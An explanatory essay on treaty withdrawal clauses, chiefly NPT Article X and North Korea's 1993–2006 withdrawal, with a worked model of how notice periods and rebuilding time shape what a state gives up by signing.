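# Treaty withdrawal clauses and the option to resume a renounced programme

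## What a withdrawal clause lets a state keep

A withdrawal clause is a treaty provision that lets one party leave lawfully without the others' consent. The best-known nuclear arms-control treaties all have one. A state that gives up a strategic programme under such a treaty promises to do without it only while it remains a party.

A treaty can end a programme and still leave the state with the right to restart it and the practical ability to do so, meaning the plants, materials and trained people. A state can have one without much of the other. How much it gives up by signing depends on both, and on what it would lose by withdrawing. Governments have faced this question over nuclear weapons for six decades. The same question would arise under any agreement to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), for instance through a cap on training compute, the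 amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). No such agreement is in force.

### Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dates from 1968 and has been in force since 1970. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) gives the full text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to make or otherwise acquire them, or seek help in making them. Article X.1 gives every party a right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", subject to three requirements.

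Under Article X.1, a state may withdraw if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger because of extraordinary events "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". A clause with this test is called a supreme-interests clause. The words "if it decides" leave the judgement to the state that wants to leave, and the article provides for no court or vote to confirm it. The state must notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance. The interval between announcing withdrawal and being legally free of the treaty is called the notice period. The notice must include a statement of the events behind the decision.

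Article X.2 of the NPT required a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for a further fixed term. In May 1995 the parties chose indefinite continuation. Article X.1 did not change, so any member may still leave on three months' notice.

### Where the wording came from

The NPT's negotiators took most of the withdrawal clause from the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the air, in outer space and under water (Centre for International Law, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, 1963). Article IV of that treaty already gave each party the sovereign right to withdraw, on three months' notice, if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, find that the NPT also requires the state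 to notify the Security Council and to include a statement of its reasons in the notice. They agree with Mohammed Shaker, whose 1980 history of the NPT is their main source, that these two additions supply an "additional brake on hasty withdrawal action without limiting the basic right of withdrawal".

Washington and Moscow disagreed about whether to include a withdrawal clause. The Soviets held that a state can always leave a treaty, so a detailed clause was unnecessary and even risky, since readers might conclude that it gave the only way out. The Americans insisted that the Senate would not ratify without one, although Nielsen and Simpson find it unclear why. The final wording accommodates both sides by opening with national sovereignty and then setting conditions.

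West Germany and Italy mattered as much. Both worried that NATO might dissolve, wanted to keep open the possibility of a jointly owned European nuclear force, and disliked renouncing nuclear weapons indefinitely while the states that had them made no matching promise to disarm. The drafters had these two governments particularly in mind when they wrote the withdrawal clause and the provision for a conference after twenty-five years. The treaty's sponsors offered the right to leave partly to get signatures they needed.

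They also left the grounds vague on purpose. In 1963 Moscow did not want to name China as a coming nuclear power, and "related to the subject matter of this Treaty" covered China without naming it. During the NPT talks American officials pointed to violations by other parties as a proper ground, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk mentioned the end of NATO and the outbreak of war. Other governments tried to shift the boundary:

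- Egypt wanted exit to depend on a breach of the treaty, or on a third state supplying nuclear weapons to someone else, so that leaving would not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power".
- Burma wanted failure to pursue nuclear disarmament in good faith to count as a ground.
- Brazil wanted a looser test, under which a state could leave over circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" its supreme interests.
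- Nigeria wanted a state to be able to leave if others' refusal to join upset the balance of power in its region. It later proposed adding "important international developments" that were likely to harm national interests.

None of these formulas reached the final text, and the objections to the two additions also failed. Brazil argued that the Security Council would include states outside the NPT, and that such states should have no role in decisions about the treaty. Romania proposed deleting the statement of reasons, arguing that a government's reasons for withdrawing were its own affair. Nielsen and Simpson find no notable objection to the three-month notice period in Shaker's account, which is odd given how much the length of notice matters. Three months is a reasonable warning of a single test explosion, but it is far less obvious that the same period suits a treaty about whole weapons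 programmes.

Commentators disagree about how strong this added restraint is. Bunn and Timerbaev read the required statement as a sign that the Security Council and the other parties may judge whether the reasons are adequate. *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* goes further and argues that the NPT and the UN Charter together limit the right, because they authorise the Council to act against a withdrawal that could threaten international peace. Nielsen and Simpson more cautiously hold that the Council may review the grounds and pass judgement but has no veto. Their reading fits the text best, because Article X requires a notice and a statement but does not require anyone to accept them. The Council can act against a departing state only through its general powers under the Charter, which it must choose to use. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* points out that the Council took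 no action when North Korea left.

Nielsen and Simpson also notice a gap in the negotiations. The diplomats discussed states that might leave because another state had broken the treaty or had armed outside it, but they seem to have given little thought to a state that leaves without such provocation.

### The default rules of treaty law

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets general rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties between states. Article 54 recognises two ordinary ways to leave. A party may follow the treaty's own provisions, or it may leave at any time if all the parties consent after consultation. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that a state that tries to leave without meeting the treaty's conditions remains a party, and possibly one in breach.

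Under Article 56, a state may withdraw from a treaty that has no exit provision only if the parties evidently intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. The wording is a compromise between lawyers who disagreed on the question. In his 1963 report to the UN's International Law Commission, Humphrey Waldock listed treaties that a state could leave without an express clause, such as trade agreements and alliances, and treaties that would continue indefinitely, including disarmament treaties. The Convention did not adopt his lists, but they suggest that an implied right to leave a disarmament treaty would be hard to establish.

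The rule was tested in 1997, when North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General and Human Rights Committee rejected the attempt. North Korea appears to have accepted the result, and it submitted its overdue report under the Covenant in 2000.

Helfer cites a study by Koremenos and Nau of 142 randomly chosen treaties, in which 60 per cent had an exit clause but more than half of the security agreements had none. The NPT's clause is generous compared with Article 56. Article X gives members an express right to withdraw on three months' notice, whereas without an exit clause they would have had a doubtful right and a year's wait.

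Under Article 70, a state no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, but withdrawal does not affect any "right, obligation or legal situation" that the treaty's operation had already created. Helfer concludes that every obligation continues in full during the notice period, and that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before or during that period, even after it has left. These are defaults, and negotiators may write stricter terms. Under Article 68, a state may also revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, so announcing withdrawal does not commit it to leaving.

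Under Article 4, the *Vienna Convention* applies only to treaties that states conclude after it enters into force for them, and the NPT is older. The Convention's rules therefore apply to the NPT only to the extent that they also bind states as customary international law. Helfer treats it as an open question whether Article 56 does.

### Legal right and physical capability

None of these rules determines whether a state could build what it renounced. Iceland is a party to the NPT and has the same right to withdraw under Article X as any other member, but it has no reactors and no enrichment plant. Withdrawal would leave it free to make a nuclear weapon three months after giving notice, but would not bring it any closer to having one.

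Iran was in nearly the reverse position in the autumn of 2026, with much of the capability to build a bomb but without the legal freedom to do so. According to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*, it held uranium enriched to 60 per cent, well above what civilian power reactors normally need but below the roughly 90 per cent associated with weapons. Producing such a stock is a good part of the work of making a weapon. Iran was also still a party to the treaty, and its foreign ministry said it would meet its treaty obligations for as long as it remained one.

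Many in Iran's parliament wanted to change that. In September, 130 lawmakers invoked Article X and cited attacks on nuclear facilities, the killing of scientists, the denial of peaceful benefits and the alleged use of inspections for espionage, according to the Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. The first of these is close to Rusk's outbreak of war. By late October, lawmakers had registered ten withdrawal proposals, but the government's stated policy was still not to build nuclear weapons, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported that a senior member of parliament was still describing withdrawal as a national demand in mid-November.

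A state's right to withdraw and its nuclear capability can also change independently. Russia had offered to take custody of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent. If Iran accepted, it would lose capability but keep its Article X right to withdraw. Giving notice of withdrawal would free Iran from the treaty after three months but would not itself increase its stock.

Article IV of the NPT protects research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and enrichment plants can produce material for reactors or bombs. Members that renounce nuclear weapons may therefore lawfully keep much of what is needed to build them.

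### The option to resume

A state that renounces a programme under a treaty with a withdrawal clause in effect keeps an option to resume it. Suppose a family sells its bakery but keeps the right to buy it back at an agreed price on three months' notice. The family doesn't have to use the right. If it does, it must pay the agreed price and may then need more months to refit the ovens before it can sell bread. The right still has some value from the day of the sale, because the family can't know how its other plans will turn out.

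A state that renounces a programme under a treaty with a withdrawal clause keeps the resumption option, which is the ability to leave the treaty and restart the programme if circumstances make that worthwhile. The state has no duty to leave. If it does, it must pay to rebuild the programme and bear the exit cost, which is any other harm that results from leaving, such as sanctions, lost benefits, damaged relations or attack.

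The effective delay is the time from a state's decision to leave the treaty until it has the renounced capability again. It depends on the notice period and the rebuilding time, which is how long the state needs to restore the capability once it starts work. If the treaty allows rebuilding during the notice period, the delay is the longer of the two. If rebuilding must wait until the notice period ends, the delay is their sum.

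A state that signs therefore gives up less than the programme itself. It gives up the value of being free to run the programme, minus the value of the option to resume it. A state that could leave easily and rebuild within weeks gives up little, even if it signs the same text as a state that gives up nearly everything because rebuilding would take ten years, under sanctions throughout.

Helfer compares exit clauses to an insurance policy and calls them a "low cost option" for governments that cannot foresee how an agreement will turn out. More states will ratify a treaty they can leave, and they may accept deeper commitments in it. The German and Italian bargaining over the NPT fits that account. But states that expect their partners to leave have less reason to invest in compliance themselves. "Low cost" also fairly describes the legal step, which takes only a letter and a wait, but for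 a nuclear programme the other burdens of exit may be much greater.

Most states never use the right to withdraw. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, involving only 191 of the 5,416 agreements in the count. The unused rights may still have been valuable, just as fire insurance is valuable even if the house never burns down. A right to leave can also serve as leverage. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press both bodies to change, and later rejoined them.

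A government that wants its programme back can either withdraw from the treaty or restart secretly while remaining a party. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) compares the two. Withdrawal is public and lawful, but the state has to announce its intentions and then wait. If it follows the procedure, it avoids the treaty's own penalties, though others may still impose sanctions outside the treaty. Covert breach avoids the announcement and the wait for as long as it stays undiscovered. Under the rule in Article 70, a state that withdraws after being discovered is still responsible for what it did as a member.

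## North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, 1993 to 2006

North Korea is the only state to announce its withdrawal from the NPT. It gave notice in 1993, suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and revived it in 2003. In between, it stopped making plutonium but kept the plants that produced it, so its case gives some evidence of how much capability a party can hold in reserve.

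### Accession and the inspection dispute

By the early 1980s North Korea had its own uranium, trained nuclear scientists and engineers, and experience of building and running nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union had helped at the start, agreeing in 1959 to supply a research reactor and to assist with what became the Yongbyon nuclear complex. According to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*, North Korea then built a 5-megawatt (electric) reactor of its own design there, which started up in the mid-1980s. The reactor ran on natural uranium, so it needed no enrichment plant. The used fuel from such a reactor contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate for use in weapons. North Korea was also building two larger reactors and a reprocessing plant, which it called a radiochemical laboratory.

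North Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, according to the *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Soviet Union had pressed North Korea to join and apparently would not supply two further reactors otherwise. No facilities at Yongbyon closed as a result of joining. The treaty did oblige North Korea to accept IAEA inspections under a safeguards agreement, but that agreement entered into force only on 10 April 1992, more than six years later.

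Inspections began in May 1992, and inspectors soon found that North Korea's declaration of its nuclear material did not match their findings. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) recounts that they concluded North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA asked to visit two waste sites that might settle the matter, but North Korea refused. In early 1993 the agency used its power to demand a special inspection for the first time, and North Korea refused again.

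### The notice of March 1993

On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It cited the joint US-South Korean military exercise Team Spirit and what it described as the inspectors' lack of impartiality.

On 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. According to a history of the agency on a United Nations website, the Council voted 13 to 0 on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining, "to invite" North Korea to fulfil its obligations. North Korea did not do so. The United States wanted stronger action, but China would not promise to withhold its veto. Bunn and Timerbaev think that China was trying to push the United States into talks with North Korea.

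On 11 June 1993, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States persuaded North Korea in direct talks to suspend its "effectuation" and to accept normal inspection of seven declared sites. North Korea still had its plants, fuel and staff, and its right to withdraw had gained it negotiations with Washington while it remained in the treaty.

American planning for the use of force and former President Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang both took place in 1994, after North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993. Accounts of the period sometimes confuse this order. Two articles that George Bunn co-wrote in 2005 place the planning before the suspension, and the one with Timerbaev also places Carter's visit before it.

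### The Agreed Framework of 1994

The suspension did not settle the dispute over access, and by March 1994 the IAEA had removed its inspectors. In May North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its 5-megawatt reactor without inspectors present, despite the agency's repeated requests. The rods contained plutonium and were also the best evidence of how the reactor had operated, so unloading them unobserved made it harder for the agency to check North Korea's declaration. The United States seriously considered military action. Carter's intervention in June helped defuse the crisis, and in the autumn the United States and North Korea concluded the Agreed Framework.

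North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors, seal its reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle both, according to a summary by NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. It would also cooperate in finding a safe way to store the spent fuel and dispose of it without reprocessing it in North Korea. IAEA inspectors would monitor the freeze. Du Preez and Potter add in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003) that North Korea also agreed to remain a party to the treaty and to come into full compliance with its safeguards agreement.

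In return, the United States promised shipments of heavy fuel oil, two light-water reactors to generate electricity, normal political and economic relations, and formal assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons. The United States, South Korea and Japan formed a consortium to build the reactors. North Korea received fuel oil but never a working reactor, although the consortium made substantial progress on the infrastructure for one.

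The IAEA verified that the freeze held and that North Korea was not producing plutonium while the agreement was in place. But the agency never managed to verify the original declaration, so nobody outside the country knew how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1994. Many observers believed it had enough for one or two weapons, though du Preez and Potter note that there was no concrete public proof.

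### How the freeze kept rebuilding time short

The 1994 Agreed Framework collapsed before North Korea was due to dismantle its reactor and reprocessing plant. Until the collapse, the reactor was idle but intact, the reprocessing plant was sealed, and the spent fuel was in storage in North Korea. The country also kept the engineers who had built and run both facilities.

The 1994 Agreed Framework began to collapse in October 2002, when American officials told North Korea they had evidence of a uranium enrichment programme. The North Koreans first appeared to confirm this and later denied it. If the accusation was right, North Korea had secretly broken its commitments to keep a second route to a bomb open while accepting oil for freezing the plutonium route. The oil shipments had stopped by the end of the year.

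North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart the reactor in one to two months and ordered out the inspectors on 27 December, who left on 31 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. By early April 2003 the reactor was running again, and North Korea was reportedly moving the stored rods to the reprocessing plant. Eight years of verified inactivity had added perhaps a few months to the time it needed to resume plutonium production.

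If the stored rods had left the country in the 1990s, North Korea would have had to run the restarted reactor for roughly two years before it had any new fuel to reprocess. It unloaded that reactor between February and July 2005, after about two years of operation, and analysts estimated that the fuel could yield plutonium for one to three nuclear devices. Dismantling the reactor would have caused a longer delay, since the original had taken from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s to build.

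The freeze still benefited the other side, because without it North Korea could have kept making plutonium throughout the 1990s and might have finished its two larger reactors. But the freeze mainly limited how much material North Korea had when it left the treaty, and did much less to lengthen the time it would need to rebuild.

### The announcement of January 2003

On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal from the NPT", to take effect the next day, in the translation kept by "The World and Japan" Database (2003). North Korea said it had only placed a "moratorium" on its withdrawal in 1993, for as long as it thought necessary, and that the United States had since abandoned its side of their joint statement. It also said its "supreme interests", a phrase from the treaty, were "most seriously threatened".

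North Korea also denied that it was leaving the treaty to build a bomb. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) quotes its statement that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" and that its activities "at this stage" would be peaceful. In the same announcement, North Korea said it might reverse its decision if the United States resumed the oil supplies, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003). Later that month its state news agency, KCNA (2003), explained that the country had joined the treaty to remove the American nuclear threat and to solve its energy problem, benefits that by this account it had lost.

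A valid withdrawal from the NPT would free North Korea to make nuclear weapons. It would also end the inspectors' legal right to be in the country, as ASIL's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* explains, because Article 26 of North Korea's safeguards agreement keeps that agreement in force only while the country is a party to the treaty.

### Reusing a suspended notice

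North Korea claimed that it needed to give only one more day of notice because it had served the rest of the three-month period in 1993. Commentators usually say that 89 days had passed, which treats three months as 90 days. By the calendar, 91 of 92 days had passed from 12 March to 11 June, which also leaves one day.

Bunn and Timerbaev object that North Korea had taken its notice back in 1993, leaving it without effect for ten years. Article X has no provision for pausing a notice and resuming it later. They add that if North Korea was completing its 1993 notice, it had to rely on the reasons it gave then, which were a military exercise and the conduct of inspectors. By 2003 its complaints were different. President George W. Bush had included it in his "axis of evil", and it believed that the United States was targeting it for a pre-emptive strike. To rely on those newer events, it had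 to give a new notice and wait another three months.

The purpose of the notice period also counts against the claim. The three months give the Security Council and the other parties time to find out what is happening and to negotiate. If a suspended notice never lapsed, any member could let 89 days of its notice run, suspend its withdrawal, and from then on be able to leave with one day's notice. The other parties would lose their three months' warning, and the member's option to resume a renounced programme would be more valuable for the rest of its membership.

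The argument soon stopped mattering in this case, because even if the announcement of 10 January was a fresh notice, the three months ended on 10 April 2003. Du Preez and Potter describe this as the generally held view of when the withdrawal would take effect. North Korea restarted its reactor before April, without waiting for anyone to agree that it was free of the treaty, so observing the longer period would not have delayed the programme much.

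### The Council's response and the first test

Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Sweden joined the United States in denouncing the announcement. The UN Secretary-General urged North Korea to reconsider and noted that no party had withdrawn in the treaty's 33 years, according to the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General*. On 12 February the IAEA's board found North Korea in further non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

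The Council did very little. China and Russia objected to its involvement, and on 8 April China stalled a statement criticising North Korea, saying that it would "complicate" diplomacy. The Council met in private on 9 April, the day before the three-month notice period ended. Afterwards its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern" and would follow developments. Du Preez and Potter report that the United States helped put the subject on the agenda but did not press for action. The Council was already split over the war in Iraq, and North Korea had said that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

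North Korea also had few benefits left to lose. Fuel oil deliveries had stopped before the announcement because of the alleged enrichment programme. Leaving made the promised reactors and normal relations less likely, but these were already in doubt. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, judged that neither North Korea nor the United States, which had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, suffered any negative consequences for withdrawing. That seems right for the legal step itself, but he was writing before North Korea tested a bomb.

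Six-party talks among North Korea, its neighbours and the United States began in August 2003. In February 2005 North Korea said it had nuclear weapons. That September it agreed to abandon them and return to the NPT, while the United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking. North Korea was now bargaining with a promise to rejoin a treaty it had left. The deal faltered almost at once over the timing of the light-water reactors and American action against a bank in Macao that held North Korean funds.

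In October 2006, three years and nine months after withdrawing from the NPT, North Korea carried out its first nuclear test, with an estimated yield below one kiloton. The Security Council then passed Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force. The resolution condemned the test and called for sanctions and embargoes on some goods.

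The time between North Korea's withdrawal and its 2006 test is a poor measure of how long it took to rebuild its programme. It regained plutonium production within months of leaving, claimed to have weapons after about two years, and may have had enough plutonium for one before it left. The test showed that it could set off a nuclear explosion by 2006, but it may have been able to earlier.

### Whether other states may judge the reasons

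North Korea's reasons appeared weak. Bunn and Timerbaev point out that Team Spirit was one of many such exercises and did not involve nuclear weapons, and that the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former president of the International Court of Justice, also objected that the unfinished Korean War and the American arsenal both existed when North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, so neither could be an extraordinary event that arose afterwards. Lawyers disagree about whether such objections have any legal force.

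George Bunn, who helped negotiate the treaty, and John Rhinelander, a former State Department lawyer, argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* that the right to leave is conditional. They rely on the Soviet delegate's reply in 1968, when Brazil objected to involving the Security Council. He said the treaty's effectiveness was bound to be related to the Council's powers over peace and security. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council could delay or stop an exit that threatened the peace, impose sanctions, or make the state give up nuclear materials it had acquired as a member. They add that these powers do not lapse when the three-month notice period ends. The Council's members had declared in 1992 that the spread of nuclear weapons was a threat to international peace.

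Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, holds that the decision belongs to the withdrawing state. He cites the words "if it decides" and notes that the state need only report the events that "it regards" as having endangered its interests. Other states may criticise its judgement but cannot overrule it. The only limit he accepts is the general duty to perform treaties in good faith, which here means that the state must be sincere and not use a pretext.

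Following the international lawyer Masahiko Asada, he similarly argues that the notice requirements are duties rather than conditions of withdrawal. A state that gives defective notice breaks a rule and may owe reparation, but its withdrawal still takes effect. Asada compares the notice requirements to the UN Charter's rule that states must report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. States often fail to report, but nobody concludes that the act was not self-defence. On this basis, Asada finds it most persuasive that North Korea withdrew on 10 April 2003.

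Joyner also draws on the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which had a nearly identical withdrawal clause. The United States cited changed circumstances rather than a specific extraordinary event, yet Russia did not challenge its right to withdraw. Bunn and Timerbaev reply that the comparison is weak because the ABM Treaty had only two parties and did not require notice to the Security Council. But Joyner can also cite a 2007 working paper on the NPT itself, in which the American government accepted that the treaty "conveys no power to stop withdrawal from taking effect" when the reasons for it are frivolous or improper.

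Joyner has the better reading of Article X. Both sides quote Mohammed Shaker's history of the negotiations, and the passages they choose are compatible. Shaker wrote that the Security Council should have the opportunity to examine a state's grounds for withdrawing, but also that the existence of extraordinary events is "left completely to the decision of the withdrawing party". That supports Nielsen and Simpson's middle position, that the Council may review the reasons but cannot block the exit. The Council may still act under Chapter VII, as it could against a state outside the treaty. Any restraint on withdrawal is therefore political, because any permanent member can veto a resolution. In 1993 and 2003 the prospect of a Chinese veto kept the Council from acting under Chapter VII.

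The requirement of good faith did not restrain North Korea much either. When it withdrew, North Korea told the other parties that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons, and about two years later it said that it had them. This looks like a strong case for finding a breach if sincerity is a legal condition, but the treaty appoints nobody to rule on that, and the proof came long after North Korea had left.

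### A membership left undecided

The parties to the NPT have never agreed on whether North Korea left. Hiroshima for Peace's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* includes it among the treaty's 191 adherents but notes that the parties have no common position on its status. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* counts "190 (191 with North Korea)". At the treaty's 2005 review conference, which North Korea did not attend, the chair dealt with the question by holding the country's nameplate aside.

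The International Peace Institute suggests why governments preferred not to recognise North Korea's withdrawal. If North Korea ever returned to the treaty, they could say it had never officially left and so avoid a precedent. If they recognised the withdrawal, they would have to either penalise North Korea or do nothing. A penalty would punish a state for using a right in the treaty, on an unclear legal basis, while doing nothing would suggest that a member may prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. Recognition would also mean accepting a new kind of nuclear-armed state, one that had promised as a treaty member not to become one.

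In May 2026 North Korea's UN ambassador said that the country would not be bound by the NPT "under any circumstances whatsoever", according to The Straits Times' *North Korea says it is not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. He was responding to that year's review conference, where Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted the final document to call on North Korea to give up its weapons. Russia, supported by Iran, objected that "this issue is closed". Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, report that the last draft did not mention North Korea's nuclear programme.

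The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without adopting a document (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The UN still counted 191 parties afterwards (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*). China's position was under scrutiny by December 2026, after its president met Kim Jong-un and neither side publicly mentioned denuclearisation. When asked whether Beijing now accepted North Korea as a nuclear power, the Chinese embassy in Seoul pointed to the ambassador's remark that the treaty's "authority, continuity and integrity" must be upheld (Kim, *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*, 2026). The question of North Korea's membership remained unresolved.

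### The limits of a single case

North Korea's case shows little about what would happen to a state that complied with a treaty and then withdrew lawfully. As Ahlström observes, the United States left the ABM Treaty because its planned missile defences would have violated it, whereas North Korea left the NPT after it had already violated its obligations. The IAEA had found it in non-compliance ten years earlier and had never been able to verify its declaration. This makes it hard to separate the consequences of withdrawing from those of violating the treaty. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments over suspected enrichment before North Korea withdrew, and the Security Council imposed the 2006 sanctions over a nuclear test, so neither penalty was for the withdrawal.

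North Korea's case shows that a state can leave the NPT on poor grounds and with a defective notice, and that the Security Council may fail to stop it. It cannot show how often that would happen, because China's attitude to North Korea strongly influenced the outcome. No state with a clean inspection record has left the treaty, so nobody knows whether the other parties would treat such a state more leniently.

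## Calculating what a state gives up

A short calculation can show what determines the value of the right to leave for a member in good standing, a value that North Korea's case does not show. The numbers in the worked example are invented, and the unit is whatever a government uses to compare good and bad outcomes.

### The value of a running programme

Take a state that has a strategic programme and has signed nothing. It does not need the finished capability now but may need it later. Three quantities describe its position:

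- q is the chance that it comes to need the capability.
- V is the value of having the capability at once when the need arises.
- K0 is the cost of completing the capability from a running programme.

If the need arises, the state gains V − K0. Its freedom to run the programme is therefore worth

F = q(V − K0).

With q = 0.2, V = 100 and K0 = 20, F is 0.2 × 80, or 16.

F leaves out the cost of keeping the programme going and any benefits the treaty would bring the state, such as a rival's restraint or better trade. A government still has to compare the value it would surrender by signing with what it would gain.

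### The value of the option to resume

Now suppose the state signs and dismantles its programme. If the need arises, it must leave the treaty, bear the exit cost X, pay K to rebuild, and wait out the effective delay of T months. A capability that arrives late is worth less, so let d be the share of its remaining value that the state loses with each month of delay. After T months the capability is worth V(1 − d)^T, and the resumption option is worth

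G = q × max(0, V(1 − d)^T − K − X).

The "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the bracket. If leaving would do the state more harm than the late capability is worth, the state stays in the treaty and neither gains nor loses from having the option.

In the example, K is 30, X is 10, d is 3 per cent and the rebuilding time R is 12 months. The treaty requires three months' notice and lets the state start rebuilding on the day it gives notice, so T is the longer of the two periods, 12 months. A capability that loses 3 per cent of its value every month for a year falls from 100 to about 69.4. Subtracting 40 for K and X leaves 29.4, and with a one-in-five chance of needing the capability, G is about 5.9. The surrendered value, F − G, is about 10.1, or 63 per cent of what the programme was worth.

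Most of that loss comes from the delay. As long as the state would in fact leave when the need arose, the two formulas combine into

F − G = q × [V(1 − (1 − d)^T) + (K − K0) + X].

Lateness accounts for about 6.1 of the 10.1. The extra cost of rebuilding, compared with finishing a running programme, accounts for 2, and the exit cost for another 2.

Both F and G are proportional to q, so the state gives up 63 per cent of the programme's value whether it thinks the chance of needing the capability is 2 per cent or 50 per cent. The share does depend on V. If V is 200, the state gives up only 45 per cent. If V is 50, the capability is worth 34.7 after a year, which is less than the 40 needed to leave and rebuild, so the state would never use the right and gives up all of the programme's value. The same is true for any V below about 58. A withdrawal clause therefore preserves the largest share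 of value for the capabilities a state would want most, which are often the ones the other parties most want it to give up.

### How notice and rebuilding time combine

N is the notice period. T is the longer of N and R if the treaty allows rebuilding during notice, and N + R if it does not. The table keeps every other number in the example fixed.

| Notice period (months) | Rebuilding during notice | Effective delay (months) | Resumption option | Surrendered value |
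|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | allowed | 12 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| 12 | allowed | 12 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| 24 | allowed | 24 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| 3 | forbidden | 15 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| 12 | forbidden | 24 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| 24 | forbidden | 36 | 0 | 16 |

If a state needs twelve months to rebuild its programme and may do so during the notice period, extending notice from three months to twelve adds no delay. Only notice beyond twelve months does. If the state may not rebuild until the notice period ends, every month of notice adds to the delay. Twelve months' notice with a ban on rebuilding therefore delays the state as long as twenty-four months' notice without one. Negotiators who settle the length of notice but not whether the state may rebuild during it have left out a term that may matter as much.

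Many treaties fall between these two rules. During the notice period, a departing state may do only what the treaty permits. An NPT member, for example, can enrich uranium under inspection but cannot make a weapon. Suppose the first nine of the twelve months of rebuilding are lawful work and the last three are prohibited. With three months' notice, the state still finishes in twelve months. With twelve months' notice, it must wait until the notice expires to start the prohibited work, so it finishes in fifteen.

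The state could also do the nine months of lawful work before giving notice. With three months' notice, it would then have the capability six months after deciding to leave. If the total cost is the same, the value it gives up falls from 10.1 to about 7.3. A member can therefore recover part of what it gave up without breaking the treaty or giving notice.

### When the right is lawful but worthless

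At an effective delay of twelve months, an exit cost above about 39 makes the right to withdraw worthless, because the capability is worth 69.4 when it arrives and rebuilding it uses up 30 of that. The state could still lawfully withdraw, but it would lose by doing so. A threat to leave would also have little effect unless the other parties underestimated the state's exit cost.

Delay can also make the right worthless. With K and X at their original values, this happens once the effective delay passes about 30 months. At twelve months, it happens if the capability loses more than about 7.4 per cent of its value per month, but at 1 per cent a month the state gives up only about 6.3.

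Assuming a steady monthly loss of value works well for a lasting danger, such as a hostile neighbour that is slowly arming, but poorly for a short war. A capability that takes twelve months to rebuild is worth nothing in a war that will end in eight, even if its value would decline slowly in peacetime. The state should therefore value the resumption option at zero for such emergencies.

### Whether to sign

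In the example, each percentage point of q lowers the treaty's value to a signatory by about 0.51 with the withdrawal clause and 0.80 without any right to leave. Suppose a government values everything else the treaty brings at 5. It would sign if it put the chance of needing the capability below about 10 per cent with the clause, or below about 6 per cent without it. A government whose estimate fell between those figures would sign only if the treaty had a withdrawal clause. West Germany and Italy may have been in that position in the 1960s. However, the clause also lets the other parties leave, which makes the treaty less valuable to each member.

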